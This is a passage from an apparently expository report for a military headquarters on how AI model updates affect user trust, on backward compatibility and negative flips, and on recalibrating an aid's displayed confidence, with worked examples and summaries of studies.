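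Players with the compatible update scored higher than they would have with no update. Players with the incompatible update scored lower, even though it made Marvin more accurate. Their scores dropped after the change and then levelled off as they learned the new pattern.

The payoffs explain the drop. In the 100 cases in the earlier table, a player who knows exactly which 80 the old version gets right accepts those 80 and earns $3.20. If the player keeps the same rule after the update, 68 of the acceptances are right and 12 are wrong, which earns $2.72 − $1.92 = $0.80. That is less than the $1.00 a beginner who knew nothing about Marvin would earn by accepting every label. Learning the new pattern perfectly would earn the player $3.40, only 20 cents more than before the update.

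The experiment has several limits. The task was artificial and the players were not professionals. All the groups got an update, so the no-update score is an extrapolation. Marvin also did not display its confidence, so players had only the object's appearance to judge by.

The effect might be larger or smaller in a headquarters. Bansal and colleagues found that people learn an AI's errors more easily when the errors depend on few features and involve no randomness. A language model's errors rarely follow a rule as simple as "blue squares", so staff may have a vaguer mental model of them, and an update would then disrupt less of what they had learned. But staff rarely find out whether they were right, as the players did after every round, so they would probably take much longer to recover.

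### How fast people revise their trust

Even with immediate feedback, people often don't change their stated opinion of an AI. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people used an AI for grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each of 7,200 trials, participants learned whether the AI had been right and then rated, from 0 to 100, how likely it was to be right in future. The rating didn't change in 67.3% of trials.

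To judge how much ratings ought to move, Biswas and colleagues used a standard formula from Bayesian statistics:

new belief = (*S* × old belief + right answers) ÷ (*S* + all answers)

*S* is how many past answers the old belief counts for. If *S* = 10, one wrong answer should lower a belief of 80% to 73%, while one right answer should raise it only to 82%. The researchers therefore caution that many of the unmoved ratings may reflect rounding, not stubbornness. Overall, ratings moved about half as far as the formula implies. When they did move, they moved about as far as they should have, and they were more likely to move after a bigger surprise.

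The experiment did not include an update, but the formula implies that experience with an old version slows learning about a new one when users aren't told of the change. Suppose an officer has seen 200 of an aid's answers, 90% of them right. The vendor then replaces the model with one that is right 60% of the time, and the officer checks 20 of its answers and finds 12 right. An officer who follows the formula without knowing about the change still expects the aid to be right 87% of the time. One who knows about it and gives the old record the weight of only ten answers expects 70%.

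### Do people assume that an update is an improvement?

Telling users about an update creates a problem if they assume the model has improved. *Watch Out for Updates* (Wang and Yin, 2023) reports three experiments on this with paid online workers. In one, 361 people judged whether mushrooms were poisonous. In the others, 394 and 412 people predicted whether borrowers would default on loans. Each participant did 15 tasks with one AI model, heard that it was being updated, and did 15 more.

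The AI explained each prediction by highlighting the two features that contributed most to it, such as the borrower's income and credit score. Within each experiment, the updated models all made the same predictions, but some participants saw the same features highlighted as before, while others saw mostly or entirely different ones.

Changed explanations had no reliable effect on how often people's final decisions matched the AI's advice. With the mushrooms, a subject few people knew, the changes had no reliable effect on reported trust or satisfaction either. With the loans, satisfaction rose by 0.38 standard deviations when the explanations switched from irrelevant features, such as the month of the loan, to sensible ones, such as income, and fell by 0.39 when they switched the other way. Trust rose and fell in the same way, most clearly among people who had understood the old model well.

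A headquarters therefore can't rely on a staff survey to learn how an update has affected use of its aid, because people may like a new version less but follow it just as often. Following it as often wasn't a mistake in these experiments, because every group got the same advice and participants never found out which predictions were right.

Among participants who had understood the old model, those who noticed more change in the explanations tended to think the new model was more accurate. Wang and Yin suggest that people expect a new version to be better, as they do with consumer products, and so take a bigger change as a bigger improvement.

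A more recent experiment tested whether people can recognise a harmful update. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), 280 people corrected the moves of a software agent that collected coloured balls on a grid and had to avoid lava. After each of five rounds of corrections, the agent switched to a new policy, or rule for choosing moves. The researchers warned participants that an update could make the agent worse. Most participants then watched the old and new policies side by side and chose which to keep.

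When an update had made the agent worse overall, people who watched the old and updated policies on the board they had just corrected chose the better policy 42.0% of the time, compared with 72.7% for people who watched them on the board where the policies' scores differed most. The two groups were about equally satisfied with their demonstrations, so asking users which demonstration they prefer would not have identified the more useful one.

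The participants may have been unusually keen to see improvement, because their own corrections had prompted the updates. The researchers also needed to know how both policies scored on every board to find the most informative one. A headquarters could use the same method only if it had questions with known answers, so that it could find where the two versions differ most.

### After a run of confident errors

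People can also trust a good model too little because of what an earlier version did. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) reports a study of how trust changes over time, in which 297 online participants played a betting game. For each of 60 questions, they saw a simulated AI's answer and its confidence, judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement, and then found out whether they were correct. The questions were fictional, so nobody could look up the answers.

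In the control group, the AI's confidence was a useful guide throughout, ranging from 45% to 85% when the AI was right and from 20% to 55% when it was wrong. Another group saw ten questions of this kind, then five wrong answers in a row with confidence between 70% and 100%, and then 45 more questions of the original kind. This group bet about 5 cents on average, compared with about 7 cents in the control group. After the five wrong answers, it earned 4.0 cents a question, compared with 5.2 cents in the control group.

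Participants earned less after longer runs of confident errors by the AI. From the 19th question on, they earned an average of $2.07 with no confident errors, $1.58 after five and $1.18 after nine. A single confident error had no clear effect on bets. After five such errors, participants became almost as good as the control group at judging when the AI was right, but their bets stayed low to the end.

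Confident errors confined to one subject, either maths or trivia, lowered bets by 0.94 cents on that subject and by 0.53 cents on the other. Underconfidence did less harm. Five right answers given with 10% to 40% confidence reduced later earnings to 4.2 cents a question.

This sequence resembles a bad update that the vendor soon reverses, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025. After the simulated AI returned to exactly its earlier behaviour, its users remained more cautious than they had been before the fault. This was reasonable, because they couldn't know that the fault was over. Credible assurance from a vendor or commander might shorten the recovery, though the experiment didn't test this. The experiment had only 27 to 40 people in each group and took under seven minutes on average, so it can't show whether mistrust lasts for weeks.

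Whether people trust an updated model too much or too little probably depends on how soon they see its errors. Participants in the betting game saw each error immediately. Staff who don't see the errors may trust a worse version for months, then trust even its good answers too little after one visible failure.

### Does a confidence display protect users?

A confidence display could make up for an outdated mental model. Marvin's players had to work out for themselves where the new errors were. If a new version gives low confidence to its negative flips (cases the old version got right and the new one gets wrong), the officer reads those cases even without knowing that the model has changed. But if it marks them 95%, the officer trusts them as much as the old version's 95% answers.

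People can learn to correct a misleading display if they get enough feedback. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) showed 200 people an AI's guesses about which colour of dot was most common, with its confidence in each guess. After each of 50 trials, participants found out whether they had been right to accept or reject the guess. The colours were equally common, so confidence was the only clue. The AI was right half the time in every group, but its use of the confidence scale differed between groups.

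| AI's confidence | Best cut-off for accepting | Participants' accuracy, first 10 trials | Participants' accuracy, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 25% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (lower when right) | 50%, accepting below it | 42% | 69% |

When confidence was reversed, 44% of participants failed to learn the pattern, compared with under 15% in each of the other groups. People seem able to shift their cut-off, but many can't give up the idea that higher confidence means a better answer.

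Li and Steyvers describe the learning with two numbers for each person, one for overall trust in the AI and one for sensitivity to its confidence:

log-odds of perceived accuracy = trust + sensitivity × log-odds of displayed confidence

After each trial, the model adjusts the person's trust value and sensitivity in proportion to how wrong their expectation was. Participants began with a trust value that made them treat 50% confidence as about 65%. They only had to lower that value to adapt to an overconfident AI, but adapting to a reversed AI required a negative sensitivity.

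Each participant used the same kind of AI throughout, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the meaning of the displayed confidence changes partway through. But the effect can be estimated from the confidence distributions. Someone who learned the standard AI's 50% cut-off and kept it after a switch to the overconfident AI would accept about half of the wrong answers, compared with about 2% at the right cut-off. Someone who kept the underconfident AI's 25% cut-off would accept nearly all of the wrong answers. The AIs separate right answers from wrong ones equally well, so a test of discrimination would not detect the switch.

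The conditions for learning were also unusually good. An ideal observer could have correctly judged 97% of the answers as right or wrong from confidence alone, much more than would be possible with the language models described earlier. Staff who get slower feedback on a weaker signal will probably need far more than 50 answers to learn.

The confidence an AI displays can also affect how people judge their own work. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that participants' self-confidence moved towards the AI's displayed confidence. Among overconfident participants, this improved calibration for those who were more confident than the AI and worsened it for those who were less confident than the AI. An update that raises displayed confidence could therefore make some staff more confident in their own wrong judgements.

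Warning people about miscalibration helps, but it can also lower their trust in an AI that is underconfident. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), helping people judge whether the AI's confidence was calibrated lowered their average trust in an overconfident AI's confidence scores from 4.92 to 4.18. It also lowered trust in an underconfident AI's confidence scores from 4.91 to 4.26 and in its predictions from 4.99 to 4.42, even though those predictions were better than its confidence implied. After an update, telling staff whether the new version is overconfident or underconfident, and by how much, would probably help them more than a general warning.

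Of these experiments, the betting game comes closest to changing the model behind a confidence display. People trusted the display while it was wrong, then bet too little once it was reliable again. None of the experiments replaced one language model with another or tested staff officers or doctors on their own work.

### Can users understand what an update has changed?

Hatherley argues that updating creates "update opacity", where even experts who inspect a system can't say why the current version answers the same input differently from an earlier version. For example, a doctor enters three facts about a patient and gets a diagnosis. After an update, the doctor enters the same three facts about another patient and gets a different diagnosis. The doctor can't examine the reasons for the change, and the newer answer isn't necessarily better. Hatherley expects this to tire users, encourage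 them to defer to the latest version, and make them slower to rebuild their mental models of the system.

Deferring to the latest version when the two versions disagree is less reliable than the new version's overall accuracy suggests. If the 100 cases in the earlier table are yes-or-no questions, the versions disagree on 29 of them (12 negative flips and 17 corrected errors). The new version is right on 17 of those 29, or 59%, compared with 85% of all cases.

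One objection is that concern about update opacity applies a double standard, since human experts also change their advice and doctors often don't know why a clinical guideline has changed. Hatherley accepts that unexplained changes by people also cause trouble, citing the shifting advice on protective equipment early in the COVID-19 pandemic. But people can answer questions about why they changed their minds, small changes to a system can alter its answers drastically, and one system can affect millions of decisions. Language models will also produce an explanation on request, which seems to weaken the first of these differences. However, a new version has no record of how the old one computed its answer, so its explanation of why the answers differ is only a guess.

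The experiments suggest that users mainly need to know where a model has changed, and perhaps not why. Marvin's players recovered by learning which objects it now got wrong, without an explanation. The people correcting the grid agent judged updates better when they saw where the two policies differed most. In the loan experiments, new reasons changed how people felt about the model but not how often they followed it. None of these studies compared users who understood an update with users who didn't, so Hatherley's claim that opacity slows relearning is plausible but untested.

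Hatherley considers several remedies and finds a weakness in each:

- Ordinary explanation tools describe only the current version, and only approximately.
- A "bi-factual" explanation would say why two versions treated similar patients differently, but it would also be approximate and would give busy users more to read.
- An update card, a short note on what changed in each release, may be too general to help with a particular case and is hard to keep up if releases are frequent.
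- Tests of the new model's performance don't show how well people will work with it.
- Developers can aim for a high compatibility score, but this tends to cost accuracy and requires agreement on the right answers, which doctors don't have for sepsis.

Until something better exists, Hatherley concludes, simpler models whose reasoning people can follow may often be the best choice for high-stakes decisions.

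That advice suits a risk score better than a language-model aid, because a simple decision tree can't draft an intelligence assessment. For a headquarters, the most promising of these remedies is probably an update card, though a narrower one than Hatherley describes. It would list the kinds of question that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong, with a few examples and the confidence shown for each. Whoever writes the card would have to run both versions on the same questions and know the correct answers.

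## Can updates be built so that they add few new errors?

An update card lists new errors only after a version contains them. Developers can also try to prevent them during training. Ordinary retraining does little to preserve the old version's right answers, because it penalizes a new error no more than an old one. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, Bansal and colleagues trained classifiers on 200 examples and then retrained them on 5,000. In the worst result, a logistic regression predicting which hospital patients would die kept only 40% of the answers it had previously got right, a compatibility score of 0.40.

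### Penalising new errors

Training adjusts a model to make a number called the loss as small as possible. The loss is high when the model gives the right answer a low probability. Bansal and colleagues added a second term:

loss = ordinary loss + λ × the new model's loss on cases the old model got right

If λ is 0, this is ordinary retraining. If λ is 2, training penalizes a mistake on a case the old model got right three times as heavily as any other mistake. A higher λ therefore helps preserve the old model's correct answers but makes its errors harder to correct.

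The earlier example, in which the old version got 80 of 100 cases right, shows the trade-off. Suppose the developer can build either of two new versions, and each error counts as a loss of 1.

| | Version X | Version Y |
|---|---|---|
| Old errors corrected (of 20) | 17 | 9 |
| Negative flips (of 80) | 12 | 5 |
| Accuracy | 85% | 84% |
| Compatibility score | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Loss | 15 + 12λ | 16 + 5λ |

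Ordinary training selects X, but Y has the lower loss when λ is above about 0.14. In the game with Marvin, a player who kept accepting the same 80 answers would earn $3.20 with the old version, $2.20 with Y and $0.80 with X.

Real trade-offs can be about as mild as this one, at least at first. When Bansal and colleagues plotted performance against compatibility for different values of λ, they could gain some compatibility with little loss of performance. Further gains in compatibility reduced performance more. Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners* suggests that when the loss is too large to justify, developers should instead explain to users how the model has changed.

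Bansal and colleagues also tried training the new model to imitate the old one's probabilities. This did worse when those probabilities were miscalibrated. Suppose the old model gave a probability of 60% to each answer in a group, and 90% of those answers were right. Imitation rewards the new model for giving 60% and penalises it for giving the correct 90%.

A single λ for everyone also doesn't account for users seeing different cases. In *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020), Martinez, Gal and colleagues gave extra weight to cases from the individual user's history. They tested several weightings for each user and chose the one that worked best on held-out cases. This improved the trade-off between accuracy and compatibility by around 20% on average. In one experiment, the model predicted whether each of ten students would answer questions correctly. The trade-off improved by more than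 300% for one student and got slightly worse for three. The students whose histories differed most from everyone else's tended to gain most.

An intelligence cell with unusual questions might therefore gain more than a supply office would. But the method depends on future cases resembling past ones, which Martinez and colleagues ensured by shuffling each history. A cell that moved to a new sector could lose the benefit.

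### From text classifiers to language models

Researchers soon found the same problem in language software. In *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021) updated classifiers built on BERT, an early language model, for tasks such as judging whether two questions mean the same thing. In every update they tested, at least 1.98% of all cases became negative flips, meaning the old model got them right and the new one got them wrong, while accuracy rose by only 1.4 points on average. This rate is a share of all cases, so it is slightly lower than the share of old right answers lost. Retraining the same model from a different random starting point alone flipped between 2.3% and 4.2% of cases on four tasks. On more complex language tasks, *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) found that up to three in ten of a new model's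 errors were ones the old model had not made.

Xie and colleagues tested two remedies: imitation, applied only to training examples that the old model got right and the new one was currently getting wrong, and an ensemble of five new models that vote. When the new model was the same size as the old one, imitation cut negative flips by 31% and the ensemble cut them by 56%. When the new model was larger, imitation cut them by 36% and the ensemble by 21%.

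*Improving Prediction Backward-Compatibility in NLP Model Upgrade with Gated Fusion* (2023) offers an explanation. Some flips come from chance events in training, and voting averages those out. Others come from real differences between the old and new models, and an ensemble that doesn't use the old model can't remove them. Adding more models to the vote soon stopped helping. Blending the weights of the old and new models takes less compute. In *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023) found that this could reduce flips without losing the gain in accuracy. They designed the method for updates that add training data.

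*MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to generative models. Organisations often adapt a general model to a task by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights. When the general model changes, they have to retrain the adapter, which causes flips. MUSCLE takes the new adapter and trains it further to match the new model on tokens it predicts correctly and the old model on tokens it gets wrong.

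| Update | Task | Accuracy: old, new, new with MUSCLE | Negative flips: without and with MUSCLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 to Llama 2 | Choosing how a passage continues | 72.7%, 72.9%, 79.5% | 10.3%, 6.1% |
| Phi 1.5 to Phi 2 | Choosing how a passage continues | 69.8%, 78.0%, 77.9% | 3.1%, 3.3% |
| Phi 1.5 to Phi 2 | School maths | 30.0%, 48.2%, 50.7% | 5.9%, 4.2% |
| Phi 1 to Phi 1.5 | School maths | 3.4%, 30.0%, 27.0% | 2.0%, 2.0% |

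The Llama update barely changed accuracy, yet it turned one answer in ten from right to wrong. MUSCLE cut those flips by 41%, but much of that reduction came from better accuracy. If flips had fallen only in proportion to all errors, they would have dropped to about 7.8%, which would account for more than half of the improvement. MUSCLE helped least when the new model was far better than the old one. In the last row, it lowered accuracy by three points and prevented almost no flips. This makes sense, since an old model that was right 3.4% of the time has few correct answers to preserve.

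These models are several generations old, and MUSCLE needs access to the weights. Newer work extends the idea to other kinds of update. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) deals with image classifiers that gain new categories, which crowd the old ones and can overturn even confident right answers. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) deals with models that learn to decline unanswerable questions. It uses held-out cases to set the threshold for declining, so as to limit how many right answers the model gives up.

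### Flips in recent commercial updates

Customers of a closed model can't see how the vendor trained it, but they can count the questions it starts getting right or wrong after an update. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) put 900 questions to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 50 times each. They called a question reliably better or worse if its success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and the change was unlikely to be due to chance.

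| Update | Test | Change in accuracy (points) | Reliably better | Reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4 to 5.5 | Graduate-level knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| 5.4 to 5.5 | Olympiad maths | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| 5.4 to 5.5 | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| 5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Graduate-level knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| 5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Olympiad maths | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
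| 5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| 5.4 to 5.6 Sol | Graduate-level knowledge | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| 5.4 to 5.6 Sol | Olympiad maths | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| 5.4 to 5.6 Sol | Following instructions | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% |

After every update, the model did reliably worse on some questions, even where overall accuracy rose. Such declines would probably be less common on routine work, because Xu and Wu chose tests that these models sometimes fail. The knowledge test included only four questions on military science. Accuracy on those fell from 54.5% to 27.0% and then rose to 43.0%, but four questions are too few to support any conclusion about military work.

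Some losses matter only to certain users. GPT-5.6 Sol's 3.9-point drop in instruction-following almost disappeared when Xu and Wu ignored minor formatting errors. A program that reads the aid's output might fail on such errors, while an officer reading the same text might not notice them.

The subjects in which performance gets worse can also differ between models. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) found that the update from Llama 3 to 3.1 raised overall accuracy, but results got worse on more physics questions than they improved on. In the update from Qwen 2.5 to 3, performance fell in law instead, though chance could have produced the total number of questions with worse results in that update.

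### Is it safer not to update?

Since updates add errors, a cautious customer might prefer to keep the old version for as long as possible. Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026), in *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, tested this choice on records of 496 children and young people with type 1 diabetes. They used a logistic regression to predict the weeks in which patients would have repeated episodes of very high blood sugar. They divided the records into six periods and compared a model that never changed with models retrained after each period.

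Retraining on all past data gave an average AUROC of about 0.65, against 0.61 for no retraining. Retraining on only the latest period did no better than leaving the model alone. Between one retraining and the next, 0% to 7% of predictions flipped, in either direction. Predictions were unstable for 5.4% of patients from lower-income households and 3.6% of those from higher-income ones.

The study supports updating models, as long as the update method is chosen carefully. It used a simple model whose predictions were weak even at their best, and it measured ranking and stability, not calibration. It provides little evidence about how often a language model should be updated.

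### What a customer can do without retraining

A customer who can't retrain a model can still compare the versions on offer. In August 2026, an organisation leaving GPT-5.4 could have moved to GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Both moves caused similar losses in knowledge and maths, but answers got reliably worse on 8.3% of instruction-following questions with GPT-5.5 and on 13.3% with GPT-5.6 Sol. An organisation that depended on exact instructions therefore had a good reason to choose GPT-5.5, the older model.

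One run of each version isn't enough for this comparison. If a model answers a question correctly half the time, two runs of the same model will give a right answer and then a wrong one 25% of the time. Across all their comparisons, Xu and Wu found 202 results that were reliably worse, but a single run of each version showed a negative flip in only 87 of them. The single runs also showed 88 flips that were not reliable losses. Cacioli estimates that three runs per question give good reliability, at least for the small models in that study. Ten runs of 200 questions on two versions would take 4,000 requests, which most organisations can afford.

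*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) points out that a prompt written for the old model may work poorly with its replacement. Staff should adapt the prompt before they count flips, or they may reject a good model because the old prompt doesn't suit it. They should also save the old version's answers and confidence figures before the vendor removes it, because nobody outside the vendor can rerun a closed model after that.

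Some flips do more harm than others. Suppose a headquarters gives a weight of 10 to questions about enemy positions and 1 to questions about road numbers. If all 12 of Version X's flips concern roads, its total is 12. If three of Version Y's five flips concern enemy positions and two concern roads, its total is 32. Version Y has the better compatibility score but would do more damage. Staff should choose the weights, and the total at which they would refuse an update, before they see the results. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) makes a similar point about monitoring, that detecting a change is not the same as governing it.

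A customer can also keep the old version for tasks it does better. Someone using Llama 3.1, for example, could send physics questions to Llama 3. Choosing a version for each question is harder. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) tried to predict flips in updates to small open models and sent the riskiest 10% of questions to the old version. Of the three cases they describe in detail, only one showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 points. The method repaired some flips but also discarded answers the new model had corrected.

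Routing requires an application that can call either version, and few can. *When the Model Retires* (2026) found that 94% of the model changes it studied in open-source applications required edits to the source code, because developers had written the model's name directly into it. Only about one change in 25 added a layer that would make the next switch easier. Routing also requires the old version to stay available, so customers should negotiate notice and an overlap period in the contract. An organisation that holds the weights itself can keep both versions as long as it has the hardware.

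### Testing compatibility and calibration together

An update can be perfectly compatible and badly calibrated. If a new version gives exactly the same answers as the old one but reports 99% confidence in each, its compatibility score is 1, even if only 80% of the answers are right.

An update can also add errors on cases the old version got right while staying perfectly calibrated. Suppose the old and new versions each give 50 answers at 90% confidence, with 45 right, and 50 at 70%, with 35 right. Both are perfectly calibrated. But if all 20 of the new version's errors fall on cases the old one got right, the new version repeats only 60 of the old one's 80 right answers, and the compatibility score is 0.75.

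Separate tests can therefore miss the errors that do most harm, which are negative flips with high confidence. The officer's new version, described earlier, made 15 errors, of which 12 were marked 90%. If it is also the version with 12 negative flips, at least nine errors must be both. A joint test would show exactly how many, by recording whether each version was right and how confident the new one was. It might find this:

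| | Marked 90% | Marked 65% |
|---|---|---|
| Right in both versions | 63 | 5 |
| Corrected by the new version | 15 | 2 |
| Negative flips | 10 | 2 |
| Wrong in both versions | 2 | 1 |

Ten of the 12 errors that reach the briefing unread are new. Staff could break the table down further by kind of question to see whether those ten concern subjects where they have learned to trust the aid.

Sheng and Lu provide some evidence on how often a confidence cut-off would catch negative flips. Among multiple-choice questions that the old model had got right on MMLU-Pro, a broad test, the new model's confidence separated those it got wrong from those it still got right with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.85. On two code-writing tests, the AUROC was 0.61 to 0.81. Flips therefore tended to come with lower confidence, which helps an officer who reads low-confidence answers.

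When Sheng and Lu included questions that the old model had got wrong, the multiple-choice figure fell to between 0.59 and 0.63, because confidence is also low on questions that neither version can answer. This is a serious problem for anyone deciding which questions to send back to the old model, but less so for the officer, who needs to catch errors whether or not they are new. These figures come from token probabilities in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and verbalised confidence may not fall in the same way when an answer flips.

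## What does recalibration take, and when does it fail?

Customers who can't retrain a model can still recalibrate the confidence it displays. They collect answers they know to be right or wrong, fit a formula that converts the model's raw confidence into the share of answers that were right, and apply it to later answers. If answers marked 90% were right 75% of the time, the aid shows 75% from then on, but the answers don't change. Fitting the formula takes seconds, but recalibration works only if customers have enough checked answers and those answers resemble later ones.

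### Three ways to correct the scale

Temperature scaling fits a single number, *T*. For a yes-or-no question it works on the odds:

new odds = (old odds)^(1/*T*)

If *T* is 2, this takes the square root of the odds, so 90% (odds of 9) becomes 75% (odds of 3), and 99% becomes 91%. A *T* above 1 pulls every figure towards 50%, which corrects overconfidence, and a *T* below 1 pushes figures away from 50%. With more than two options, the method divides each option's raw score by *T* before converting the scores into probabilities, so the model's preferred answer stays the same. Staff choose the *T* that gives the known outcomes the highest probability. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that adjusting this one number often worked better than more complicated corrections.

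Platt scaling fits two numbers:

new odds = *B* × (old odds)^*A*

*A* has the same effect as 1/*T*. *B* raises or lowers all the odds by the same factor, so Platt scaling can correct an aid whose probabilities are too high across the whole scale. In practice, staff fit both numbers at once with logistic regression.

Isotonic regression assumes only that accuracy does not fall as confidence rises, and it needs no formula for the relationship between them. It starts from the share of right answers at each confidence level and merges neighboring levels wherever the higher one has the lower share.

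| Raw confidence | Checked | Right | Share right | Figure after isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 11 | 55% | 52.5% |
| 70% | 20 | 10 | 50% | 52.5% |
| 80% | 20 | 14 | 70% | 70% |
| 90% | 20 | 16 | 80% | 80% |

Isotonic regression can correct confidence scores that are too high at the top of the scale and too low in the middle, which Platt scaling can't. But it estimates many values instead of one or two, so with few labels (answers checked as right or wrong) it mostly fits chance patterns in them. In 2005, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that it needed about 1,000 labelled cases to match or beat Platt scaling.

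All these methods rely on an assumption, stated by Guo and colleagues, that the checked cases come from the same distribution as the later ones, and drift breaks that assumption.

### Why temperature scaling can't correct a base rate

When the base rate changes, the correct adjustment multiplies all the odds by the same factor, as shown earlier. For the aid that moved from the active sector to the quiet one, the factor is 1/9. Platt scaling can make exactly this correction, with *A* = 1 and *B* set to multiply the odds by 1/9, but temperature scaling can't.

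| Raw chance of attack | True chance in the quiet sector | Temperature scaling, *T* = 2 | Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 92% | 91% | 92% |
| 90% | 50% | 75% | 50% |
| 50% | 10% | 50% | 10% |
| 10% | 1% | 25% | 1% |

No other value of *T* solves the problem, because every *T* leaves 50% at 50%. A *T* that lowers the high figures also raises the low ones, which were already too high.

Temperature scaling can leave a network's average predictions systematically different from the true share of each class, even when the data have not shifted. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019) found this in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, and removed much of the bias by adding a correction for each class. For two classes, this is the same as Platt scaling.

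Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, tested what happens when class frequencies change after recalibration. They resampled five labelled collections, including financial news and hate speech, to make some classes more common and others rarer. The seven systems they tested included Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option on a list instead of writing text. In 31 of 35 combinations of system and collection, the shift raised calibration error more for temperature-scaled probabilities than for raw ones. The scaled probabilities could still be better calibrated after the shift, because they often started with much lower error.

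### Correcting a base rate without outcomes

Staff can sometimes estimate a new base rate before they know any outcomes. In the quiet sector, the pattern of fuel trucks and radio silence appeared on 36 of 200 days. The aid shows a 90% chance of attack on those days and 10% on the other 164, an average of 24.4%. That is well below the active sector's 50%, so attacks are probably rarer in the quiet sector. Staff take 24.4% as the new base rate, correct every figure with the base-rate formula, and average again, which gives 16.2%. Repeating these steps gives 13.2%, and the average eventually settles at 10%, the true rate.

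Alexandari and colleagues found this procedure hard to beat in tests on images, provided that they corrected the class bias first. A general language model has no known base rate from training, so Iqbal and colleagues instead used its average prediction on unlabelled cases from before the shift. On hate speech, this lowered Jev's expected calibration error under shift only from 0.271 to 0.254. A correction that also used labelled cases lowered it to 0.071, mostly by fixing errors that existed before the shift.

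The procedure can also do harm, because it relies on attacks looking the same as before. Suppose the opponent starts parking decoy trucks in the active sector, as in the earlier example, and the pattern appears on 150 days out of 200. The procedure then estimates that attacks follow 81% of days and raises the warning from 90% to 97.5%, when the true chance is 60%.

### Stated confidence that clusters on a few values

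Verbalised confidence tends to cluster on round numbers, so an aid may use only 90%, 95% and a few lower values. The simplest remedy is for staff to count how often answers given each common value were right, and display that percentage instead of the stated one.

| Stated confidence | Checked | Right | Displayed from now on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 150 | 129 | 86% |
| 90% | 120 | 90 | 75% |
| Below 90% | 30 | 15 | 50% |

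Confidence values that the aid rarely gives need some caution. If it gave 97% for only four answers and all four were correct, displaying 100% would be rash. Staff can instead add ten imaginary answers and assume they are correct at the aid's overall rate, here 78%, which gives (4 + 7.8) ÷ 14 = 84%. The imaginary answers affect the result less as real ones accumulate.

Platt scaling can also work on stated figures, but a stated 100% has infinite odds, so staff have to replace it with something like 99.5% before fitting. Jev sometimes gave an option a probability of exactly zero, which causes the same problem. Iqbal and colleagues found that their choice of replacement value could change the calibration error after temperature scaling by up to 3.1 percentage points.

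In this example, no answer now reaches 90%, so the officer's rule requires reading all of them. The new figures are accurate, but the officer can't use them to pick out a group of answers that is right nine times in ten, because the aid's own labels don't separate out such a group. The officer could lower the cut-off to 85% and accept about 14 errors per 100 unread answers.

A better prompt may get finer distinctions from the model. Hsiao tested a fuller prompt, with a warning about overconfidence and a debate between both sides, and it spread the figures out. On a measure where 100% means a model uses the whole scale evenly, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose from 75.8% to 89.6%. Staff would have to refit the mapping after such a change.

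### How many checked answers does it take?

Before correcting a confidence band, staff need to know whether it is wrong. Statisticians calculate the number of checked answers needed with a standard formula:

*n* = [(1.96 × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) ÷ (*p*₀ − *p*₁)]²

Here *p*₀ is the accuracy the label promises and *p*₁ is the accuracy staff want to be able to detect. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For a 90% band that is really right 80% of the time, the top line is 0.588 + 0.336 = 0.924. Dividing by 0.1 and squaring gives about 85.4, so staff need 86 answers. (The figure of roughly 70 given earlier came from a test that looks only for a fall in accuracy. This one also looks for a rise.)

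Halving the gap nearly quadruples the number, and bands closer to 50% need more answers because their outcomes vary more.

| | To detect a 10-point shortfall | To detect a 5-point shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 90% band | 86 | 316 |
| 80% band | 137 | 528 |
| 70% band | 172 | 676 |
| All three bands, one subject | 395 | 1,520 |
| All three bands, four subjects | 1,580 | 6,080 |

There are no public figures for how many answers a headquarters can confirm in a month, so suppose it is 40, spread evenly over the three bands and four subjects. Testing the 90% band for a ten-point shortfall then takes about six and a half months if staff pool the subjects, and more than two years if they test each subject separately. Detecting a five-point shortfall in one subject takes nearly eight years, and the vendor will almost certainly have withdrawn the model by then.

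Using a stored set of questions with known answers avoids waiting for outcomes. The aid can answer 1,580 of these questions in an afternoon, but the answers must not have been in the model's training data.

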